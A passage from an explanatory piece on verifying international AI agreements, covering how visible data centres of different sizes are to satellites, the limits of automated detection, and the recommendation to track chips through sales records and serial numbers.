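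Chips also need electricity, cooling and a building, whereas Iraq could bury a missile in the desert. This helps inspectors find large sites, but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what a satellite could see at three sizes, and the last column applies their figures to the example:

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Visible signs | Sites needed for 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building | 5 |
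| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 45 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 450 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an automated method for recognising data centres, which found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is only one study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test. If a state conceals its data centres, they think inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that would include a single site holding all 45,000 unverified chips.

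Splitting the chips among smaller sites would make them harder to find but still usable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could work together on one large training run. It recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centres. For chips sold before tracking began, that means checking sales records, serial numbers and the remains of chips reported destroyed.
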